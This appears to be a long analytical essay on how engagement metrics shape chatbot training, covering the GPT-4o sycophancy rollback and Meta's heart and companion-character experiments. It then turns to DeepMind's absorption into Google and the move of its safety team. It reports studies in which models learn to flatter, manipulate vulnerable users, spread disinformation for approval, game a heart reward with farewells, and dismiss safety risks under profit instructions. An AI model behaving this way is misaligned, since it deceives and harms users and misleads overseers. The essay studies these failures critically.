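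A developer could therefore raise *w* from 0.1 to 0.35, see the same answer win each time, and conclude that the engagement term was harmless, when a slightly higher weight would reverse the result. The threshold also depends on how accurate the quality score is. If the raters themselves favor flattery and give the flattering answer 0.65 for quality, the threshold falls to about 0.23. Every prompt has its own threshold, so a real model would probably become more flattering gradually as *w* rises.

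Chai Research, which runs a companion app, tried this early. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes its method. The company trained a reward model on automatic labels from users' behaviour, had the chatbot write several replies at a time, and discarded the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Both are measures of engagement, so they don't show whether the longer conversations left anyone better off.

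In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a company that looked only at averages would probably see nothing wrong. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

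Meta has tried the method on real users of its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, so the reward deliberately included a stand-in for a product metric. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher.

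The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0 (the baseline), 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. With a weight of 0.1, the model got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell 4%. With a weight of 0.3, it got 28% more hearts and its helpfulness score fell 16%. Safety scores fell for both. The gain in hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

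The aggressive version also said goodbye more often. The researchers had picked hearts as a signal for their link to retention, but people often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. The model therefore learned to produce farewells, sometimes turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

Han and colleagues say their method raises hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that achieved the 28% lost 16% in helpfulness. More worrying for alignment, they found that the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals, so any honesty in the finished chatbot had to come from the other rewards.

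### Choosing the version that brings people back

A company can select for engagement even if no training reward measures it. Engineers make several versions of a model from slightly different recipes, and the versions behave slightly differently. The company compares them in an A/B test, releases the one with the highest rate of returning users, and starts the next round from that version. Over many rounds, this can change the model's behavior a lot, even if nobody knows which traits bring users back.

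In the toy model from earlier, minutes of use are *m* = *u* + *f*, the sum of useful minutes and minutes won by flattery. Suppose a company has five versions, and *u* and *f* vary independently along bell curves of equal width. Picking the version with the highest *m* raises both by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Suppose instead that the company first discards every version that does poorly on tests of intelligence and safety, so that the five it keeps differ only half as much in usefulness as in flattery. Measured in standard deviations of flattery, the winner will then average about 1.0 higher in flattery but only 0.26 higher in usefulness. So the better the company's tests of usefulness, the more its A/B test selects for qualities those tests don't measure, such as flattery.

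OpenAI followed a similar procedure in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how engineers made many candidate updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

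The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the HH update felt off, according to one member, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. One user mocked the new version by proposing a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Two days after the release, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update.

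OpenAI admitted in its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the café example, this would be like raising *w* past the threshold, although OpenAI has not published its weights.

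According to the same account, automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the model on the basis of the good test results, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results are good.

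OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns", but the claim that HH won on daily return visits comes from the employees. The company told the Times that it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

The episode is the best-documented case of user feedback making a major chatbot worse, but the effect of the feedback can't be isolated, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that each "may have played a part". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

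A Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, suggests that the reliance on user signals began earlier. It describes a method called "local user preference optimization", which drew on comparisons that ChatGPT showed its users millions of times a day. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on these signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. One described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Some of this gain in popularity may have come from clearer writing or a nicer manner, neither of which is a fault.

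Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, according to the same report. Altman nevertheless asked for "better use of user signals" in a December 2025 memo about catching up with Google. OpenAI told the Journal that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances the feedback with expert review. OpenAI has no consumer parent company, so a lab can evidently adopt these signals without one.

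### Fine-tuning on answers that users liked

User preferences can also enter through the training data. In rejection sampling, a developer has a model write several answers to each prompt, keeps the best-scoring one and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. If the score depends partly on what users liked, the next model will learn to imitate those answers, but a person reading the dataset would see only ordinary conversations.

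Meta has described such a system for the companion characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) write that these models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The researchers tried predicting several kinds of user behaviour and kept two: whether the user would carry on talking within ten minutes, and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to help rank candidate answers for the fine-tuning data.

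The researchers decided not to use the two signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and the researchers recognised this as the problem OpenAI had met with ChatGPT. The precaution was sensible, because ranking training data puts less optimisation pressure on a noisy signal than reinforcement learning does. But engagement was still part of the reward. The main reward model was trained on the choices of paid annotators, whom Meta had asked to rank replies by how engaging they were.

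Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta ran seven-day A/B tests on eight new versions. It measured breadth, the average share of days on which a person used the characters, and depth, the average amount of use among people who used them. Seven of the eight beat the version they replaced, by up to 8.8% on breadth and 19.4% on depth.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model preferred its replies 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, well above the usual range, but depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep its preference rate below 65%. A check like this can help catch a reward model that no longer predicts engagement, but it doesn't protect users if pursuing engagement harms them. The team's list of response characteristics includes emojis, positive sentiment and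 preachy tone, but not sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the project, but that figure doesn't show how much of the increase was warranted.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how this kind of training affects honesty. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 personas, each of whom chose between two messages. The simplest form of training fine-tuned the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. A second form, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

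In the headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests with the untrained model. The sales and election comparisons combine results from different training methods or models. The table uses only text feedback and one model per row.

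| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 188.6% increase is a rise from only 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, but nearly three times as many false posts would matter a good deal on a large platform. In the last row, Llama's disinformation fell while its engagement rose. This is an exception, since harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, but it shows that a model can gain an audience's approval without becoming less honest.

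The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check an invented feature against a product description. Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch, choosing it in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful throughout, but the increases still occurred.

### Business goals in the system prompt

A company could use a system prompt to push a model towards a product metric. A system prompt changes a model's behaviour without training, and a product manager can rewrite it in an afternoon. OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery on the Sunday night before it restored the older version.

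The best evidence comes from *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), which tested eight reasoning models from eight companies. Each model acted as a financial operations assistant at a fictional manufacturer and reviewed a document with an ambiguous warning sign. In one document, workplace safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold. Some prompts included an extra paragraph with instructions to maximise the company's profitability, to avoid escalating routine matters, and to avoid missing serious ones.

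Over 3,600 trials, the profit instruction raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share of answers that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models almost always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but with the instruction they used financial arguments more often to dismiss it and less often to support an investigation. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely moved.

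A follow-up with four models tested other goals and left out the warning about over-escalation. The goal "Maximize growth" raised risk-dismissing judgments by 9.7 points and a plain profit goal raised them by 8.3, while a goal concerned only with safety had almost no effect. The growth goal comes closest to a consumer company's situation, since many of these companies want more users. However, an instruction to use sound business judgment also raised risk-dismissing judgments, by 7.2 points. Any reminder of being in business may make some models more relaxed about risk, in which case the exact metric would matter less than So suggests. The experiments didn't test a chatbot instructed to lengthen conversations, and they deliberately used borderline cases. When a document described an obvious danger, every model escalated it regardless of instructions.

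### How much flattery comes from earlier training?

Developers and researchers often attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences. If most of it has other causes, a company could remove every engagement signal and still have a sycophantic model.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced sycophancy through three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, agreed with a user's stated opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

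This weakens the claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, but it is limited evidence about the effect of thumbs-up buttons on a live product, because none of the three families had been repeatedly trained on millions of users' clicks. Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on older preferences. OpenAI describes using example answers written by "existing models", and an earlier chatbot's answers could contain flattery it learned from its raters.

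*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a 2026 study of 13 model checkpoints, attributes some of the conflicting results in this field to tests that count how often a model changes its answer. Such a count combines how hard the user's claim pushed the model with how firmly the model held its original answer, and post-training mostly changes the firmness. Yang and colleagues used this kind of count in one of their three tests. The same study cites a formal result by Shapira and colleagues (2026) that optimising a model against a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data. Both findings could be right, because a model may be fairly sycophantic before any user has interacted with it, and a feedback reward may then make it worse, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

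### When returning users have been well served

OpenAI's defence of return visits has some merit. People go back to tools that work, and OpenAI is surely right that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, although optimising hard for hearts reduced helpfulness. Data from real users can also expose failures that a lab's own staff would miss. For example, Meta's characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. After the team collected these failures from live conversations and trained on them, the error rate on a hard set of test cases fell from 75% to 1.5%.

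Satisfaction tracks usefulness best when users can check the answer themselves and soon find out if it was wrong. A programmer can run a piece of code and learn within seconds whether it works, but the woman with the café may need a year to find out whether an answer was right. If the company waited until then to ask how satisfied she was, the corrective answer might score 0.7 for engagement and the flattering one 0.3. The corrective answer would then score higher on both measures, so no value of *w* could put the flattering one ahead. OpenAI was following similar reasoning when it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

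Measuring later won't help if the person has grown attached to the flattery. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT the most. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but it does mean that a company can't take high usage as a sign that its heaviest users are doing well. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them grieved for the model, and their daily use would have counted as strong retention.

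Signals can also mislead about simple things. Someone who asks how to reset a router and gets a perfect answer will probably close the app, so a reward for continuing the conversation would count that answer as a failure. Rewarding hearts has the opposite fault, because it favors goodbyes. Combining several signals might cancel some of these errors, but none of them measures harm to people outside the conversation, such as people who read a false post that delighted the user.

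In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that honesty should be a constraint on training instead of one more term in the reward. In the café example, the developer would rule out any answer that misrepresents the finances, then compare the rest by reward. Engagement could still decide between two honest answers, but no matter how heavily it was weighted, it could not cause a false one to be chosen. However, someone has to detect the false answers, and a flattering model can still do a lot of harm with true statements and careful omissions.

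### What Google and Meta have disclosed

Meta has trained models on engagement signals, according to its own researchers. The heart experiment shows that Meta did this in versions of its general assistant that real users tried, but it doesn't show that the practice became standard. The companion characters are a stronger case because Meta released successive versions to the public. *CharacterFlywheel* lists Meta Superintelligence Labs as the employer of most of its authors, although the releases it describes ended in April 2025, before Meta created the lab. Both projects started from Llama models, so neither shows how Meta trains Muse, its current frontier model family.

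Google's practice is less clear. The company has long told users, in its privacy notice for the Gemini app, that it may use their conversations and feedback to improve its machine-learning technology. That would permit both a reward based on thumbs-up ratings and engineers reading complaints to fix bugs. Alphabet has also reported higher engagement per user, but a company can measure engagement after a launch without having used it to train the model or to choose which version to release.

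## What happened to DeepMind's independence inside Google?

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million, according to three people familiar with the deal, and then mostly left it alone. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it for 16 years, said in a 2024 documentary that the sale had allowed the company to stay in London, "not deal with products, do pure research". By 2026 DeepMind was building the models behind Google's search engine, cloud services and chatbot, and its head was also in charge of the chatbot. DeepMind has lost much of its independence. It is harder to say whether Google's user numbers were the cause, because rival labs and business customers were putting much the same pressure on DeepMind.

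### Nine years without a product

Time reports that DeepMind's leaders sold to Google on the condition that it never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, and that for many years the lab ran with a high degree of independence from Google's California headquarters. One division applied DeepMind's research to Google's business, for instance to make data centres more efficient and Android batteries last longer, but this produced no new business. Google's control was loose enough that in 2016 Hassabis promised $1 million to the winner of a match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol without first getting Google's approval, according to a person familiar with the finances.

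The best-known result of those years is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind gave it to millions of scientists for free, and Hassabis and a colleague won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. It has never earned Alphabet much money. Three people say Hassabis had told staff to look for problems so big that solving them could win a Nobel. A prize is also a measure of success, but not a financial one. Google says a Nobel was never an end in itself.

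*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites an earlier Reuters finding that Hassabis also worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. One was a project to apply AI to financial trading, which began with talks with the asset manager BlackRock and grew to more than 20 researchers and engineers. People familiar with it say Hassabis's attention was elsewhere and the project faded away. But former employees also say that financial markets proved difficult for the AI, which may be why the project failed. Google declined to discuss it, saying only that its teams constantly reassess their priorities. Hassabis's allies at Google deny that he neglected the business.

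Another supposed refusal is weaker evidence. Four people say that around 2019, OpenAI's leaders proposed that if either lab came close to human-level AI, it should tell the other and the two should then work together. Hassabis turned them down. People familiar with the offer say OpenAI wanted to stop either lab from cutting corners on safety, so the refusal is better evidence of Hassabis's wish to stay in control than of his attitude to revenue.

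Even in this period, DeepMind's freedom depended on Alphabet's permission. When Hassabis tried to make the lab a separate Alphabet company in 2015, executives told him that AI was too strategic to let go and that Google was DeepMind's only customer. A later bid for more autonomy, which included a plan for a separate board, failed in 2021. Alphabet could be patient because Search was very profitable and nothing threatened it until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

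### How the chatbot came to the lab

In April 2023 Sundar Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research team. Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. In his announcement, published by Google, Pichai listed what AI had done for Search, YouTube, Gmail and Pixel phones before promising more capable systems, built more safely. Hassabis became head of the combined unit. His lab lost its separateness, but he gained a good deal of power inside Google, which may be why he accepted the merger after years of seeking more independence.

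DeepMind had considerably less room for pure research after the merger, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese article about the lab's in-house political philosopher. The article also cites Hassabis's remark that OpenAI and Microsoft had driven their tanks onto Google's lawn and that this was now wartime.

Two more transfers followed in 2024. In April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining teams building large models would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind, so that Google's product divisions would have a single place to go for models. Google Research kept the basic computer science. In October, he moved the Gemini app team into the lab, and the team's head, Sissie Hsiao, began reporting to Hassabis. Since then, one person has been responsible for both frontier research and a mass-market chatbot. This arrangement was nearly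 two years old when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over.

Mobile World Live quotes Pichai's explanation that bringing the teams together would "improve feedback loops" and get new models into the app faster. The phrase "feedback loops" covers both fixing bugs that users report and training on users' reactions, as does the app's privacy notice. The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind* suggested that Google might also have been preparing for a possible breakup by the US government.

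There is some evidence that alignment research still reached Gemini's training after all this. 虎嗅网 reports that Google's training of Gemini has been influenced by Iason Gabriel's research on sycophancy, which he describes as a kind of reward hijacking in which an AI that seeks people's approval learns that flattery is the most efficient way to get it. DeepMind's engineers also assess models using a framework from Gabriel's team that treats alignment as a matter between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A lab that had adopted engagement as its goal would probably not take advice from someone whose work explains why that goal goes wrong. However, Google has published nothing that would establish how much the advice changed Gemini's behaviour.

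### Papers under embargo

By spring 2025 the lab had also tightened its review of papers that might interest competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises a Financial Times report based on interviews with current and former employees. Managers delayed some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including papers with sensitive details about Gemini and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. They also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' models, to avoid seeming hostile. Teams working on Gemini products got more resources than teams doing research.

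DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. One former scientist told the Financial Times that the company now gave more weight to its product and cared "less about research for the public good".

These restrictions have different causes. Any company competing in AI would hide how it built its best model, even if it didn't own a search engine. Suppressing an unflattering comparison is closer to taking on Google's product metrics, because managers are then judging a paper by its effect on a product. The block on papers about rivals' weaknesses is the most worrying for safety. If a DeepMind researcher finds a way to make another company's model explain how to build a weapon, that company's engineers need to know, and so do other labs whose models may have the same flaw. A private warning to the company would not help those other labs.

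The rules may also have weakened the researchers' bargaining position. In the model by Scharfstein and Stein, headquarters gives a division more resources when its managers could easily find jobs elsewhere, and a scientist's résumé is mostly published papers. An anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that a publishing ban is a "career killer". The effect was probably greatest for junior staff, because the lab's most prominent researchers had no trouble getting offers. By 2026 Google was paying some of its people large retention bonuses.

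### Hassabis steps back

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day operations as a senior vice president of Google, and nobody took the title of chief executive. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind, according to Cai. At a meeting the next day, he and Hassabis told staff that their daily work would stay the same, but that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

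*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) gives two slightly conflicting accounts of the change. In Google's account, Hassabis chose to go. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) supports this account, citing two people familiar with his thinking. They said he had been handing Gemini and consumer strategy to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year, that nobody had pushed him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive.

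Other reporting describes power moving to Google's headquarters. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that much of the lab's leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) nevertheless reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View.

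Both stories could be true. A founder who is tired of managing makes it easy for headquarters to draw the lab closer, and his reasons for leaving don't affect who makes the decisions afterwards. When control moved is more useful to know. Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year, according to five of Cai's sources, and in 2025 Pichai had given him a second job as Google's chief AI architect, with the task of putting Gemini into the company's products. 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务* quotes Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, making the same point, that the August change only formalised what was already the case. So any problems with Gemini in 2025 or early 2026 arose largely under Kavukcuoglu, before the formal change.

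Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep-learning team and led some of its best-known early research. But colleagues elsewhere in Google regard him as more interested in commercial uses than Hassabis was. Even before he moved to California, he was DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI models to other businesses. If he brings the parent company's priorities into the lab, they may well be those of Cloud's customers, who care whether a model completes a job and have little interest in how long people spend talking to it.

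Research with no connection to Gemini is most at risk. The leaders who left in August included the chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Three sources told Cai that staff under some of those leaders had unusual freedom to pursue such research. Google did not immediately tell these staff what would happen to their teams. Alphabet became a founding investor in the company that Dean and a colleague set up to automate scientific and engineering discoveries, and Google Cloud became its partner. This arrangement looks similar to a pattern Seru found, in which companies that had bought innovative firms tended to move research outside through alliances and joint ventures.

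### What DeepMind's accounts measure

DeepMind's British filings show more than $7.8 billion of revenue over the five years to the end of 2024, and more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital spent on operating expenses. All of the revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, which paid for DeepMind technology in their own products, so it may be a poor measure of how commercial the lab has become.

A transfer price is the price that two companies with the same owner agree for a sale between them. Tax authorities want it to resemble what unrelated companies would pay, but nobody else sells what DeepMind sells, so there is no market price to copy. In such cases, groups often pay a research subsidiary its costs plus a small margin. With a 5% margin, a lab that spends £1 billion reports revenue of £1.05 billion and a profit of £50 million. If it spends £2 billion the next year, its revenue and profit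 both double, even if no product team has used any of its work.

The jump in DeepMind's turnover in 2020 doesn't show that the lab became correspondingly more useful to Google's products. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported that turnover more than tripled that year, from £265.5 million to £826.2 million, and that the lab made a profit of £43.8 million. DeepMind gave no specific reason, and there were suggestions of creative accounting. The profit was about 5.6% of the remaining £782.4 million of turnover, which is roughly what a cost-plus arrangement would produce, although one year's figures can't prove that Google used one.

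The accounts also cover only part of Google DeepMind. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 covers DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company. Google DeepMind also includes the former Google Brain staff in California, and much of their cost probably appears elsewhere.

Alphabet used to report DeepMind's finances under "Other Bets", alongside experimental businesses such as self-driving cars. Since 2023 it has reported the cost of shared AI research, including the development of its general models, under "Alphabet-level activities". The reported profits of Google Services, the segment that contains Search and YouTube, therefore exclude the cost of developing Gemini, even though Gemini now generates many of the answers on the search page.

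This treatment gives the lab some protection. DeepMind's budget isn't in the segment, so the head of Search can't improve the segment's reported profit by cutting it. But the lab also has no revenue of its own to show what it is worth, so its funding depends on what Pichai thinks it contributes. The main effect for outsiders is that they can't tell from the accounts whether alignment work is getting a larger or smaller share, because one line combines Gemini's training with other research.

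### The contest for chips

Chips have been more of a constraint than money. Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and three groups want them: DeepMind to train models, the consumer products to answer users, and Google Cloud to serve paying customers. Cloud has the easiest case to make because its revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the reshuffle, argues that DeepMind was supposed to support businesses such as Cloud but has competed with it over products and resources.

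One source told Cai that senior Cloud leaders expect Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease these tensions. They may expect more chips, or only faster agreements with someone they already know. Chips also caused conflict inside the lab. Two sources told Cai that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left areas such as coding short of resources. Google declined to comment on these claims, though Pichai had told analysts in July that the company would keep building infrastructure to relieve the shortage.

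Work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help, also competes for the chips. A source told Cai that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who holds no executive title, has used his informal power to steer resources towards it. No product metric explains this preference, which seems to reflect Brin's own view of what will win the race. It may matter more for alignment than anything the Gemini app does, because a system that rewrites itself is harder to check than one that people have built.

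The theory of internal capital markets predicts that a research unit will lose chips after its parent runs short of cash or capacity. Albergotti notes that in July 2026 Alphabet reported negative free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, for the first time since it went public in 2004. The leadership change came two weeks later. This sequence fits the theory, but Alphabet was short of cash because it was spending heavily on AI, about $190 billion that year, and Pichai promised in his memo to speed up work on the most advanced models. DeepMind's Gemini teams may well have gained chips, and any shortage more likely hurt researchers who worked on something else.

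### Moving the people who test for danger

In late August 2026 Google told staff it would move a team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and discussions on a staff message board. The other published accounts rely on her reporting and do not independently confirm it.

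The AI responsibility team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. This second job is the closest thing Google has to a check on the pursuit of engagement, because a team that studies lonely users may find that the app serves its most frequent users worst.

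Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that team members feared they would lose independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing its responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

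Two years earlier, Google had argued the reverse. In April 2024, Pichai moved responsible-AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind because he wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The later move puts responsibility staff closer to one another but further from the models. Either arrangement could be sensible, but the later one reduces their contact with developers. Suppose the developers plan to let Gemini remember a user's conversations for years. A psychologist working near them could hear about it in January and have a study of emotional dependence running by March, while one in another division may hear about it only when the launch schedule arrives, with just enough time to test whether the feature works.

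The move may also have advantages. Inside DeepMind, the testers worked for the same executive who runs the Gemini app. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports separating work that is hard to measure from work that is easy to measure, and a safety team outside the app's chain of command might find it easier to deliver bad news. But the team moved to global affairs, which has to persuade governments that Google's products don't need stricter rules. A report that Gemini gave useful advice on growing a pathogen would make that harder. So the pressure on the team would come from the politics of regulation, and only indirectly from user numbers.

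Google has tried something like this before. Its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, sat in the compliance office of global affairs. OODA Loop reported in January 2024 that the team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it, which left some employees wondering about the company's commitment. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form. The team's fate suggests that a place in global affairs offers little security, though this one may fare differently.

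How much the move matters depends mostly on who can stop a launch. In its February 2026 report on responsible AI, Google described expert reviews before every AI launch and a check on whether the safeguards are adequate, but even a thorough review can be only advisory. If Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind, those presumably include releasing a flagship model, and he would decide whether to heed a warning.

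### Did Search and chat set the agenda?

The best evidence that DeepMind took on Google's product metrics comes from engineers who think this made Google's models worse. One told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google failed to prioritise coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals were pulling ahead on coding and agents. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* reports much the same explanation from a DeepMind employee who worked on model training. Google had promised its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026 but still hadn't released it in August.

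This fits the multitask model's prediction for a parent whose main product is under threat. The story is also more believable because neglecting coding was a damaging mistake, and Google is unlikely to have chosen to lose ground there for any other purpose. A Google spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were working on it.

But the evidence is thin. Both employees are anonymous and could be the same person, since the articles appeared within weeks of each other. People who work on a delayed model also have reasons to blame the priorities they were given. Cai's sources blamed a shortage of chips and quarrels among project leaders, which would have slowed coding even if nobody at Google had been worried about Search. Even without a parent company, DeepMind would have felt some pressure to beat OpenAI at chat, because the two labs compete.

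The story is also weaker evidence about alignment than it appears. Google neglected coding in favour of search and chat, so one kind of product lost out to another. Showing that alignment lost out would require a case in which safety researchers gave up chips or staff for the sake of user numbers. The closest evidence is the Financial Times report that Gemini teams got more resources than research teams, but that comparison covers all research, from protein folding to the study of deceptive models.

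AlphaFold, the abandoned trading project and Google's promise of research autonomy are evidence against the view that DeepMind inherited Google's product metrics. The first two are good evidence, but only about the period before the merger, when DeepMind had no consumer product. It could do that work partly because Hassabis was willing to disappoint executives at headquarters, and he no longer runs the lab. The promise is current, but Google gives up nothing by making it, and it doesn't specify how many chips the autonomous researchers will get. A large, expensive project with no use in any product, begun after 2024 and still running a few years later, would be better evidence. Cai does report that under Hassabis the lab kept up a wider range of research than its rivals even while it was building Gemini, so the merger didn't immediately turn it into a product team.

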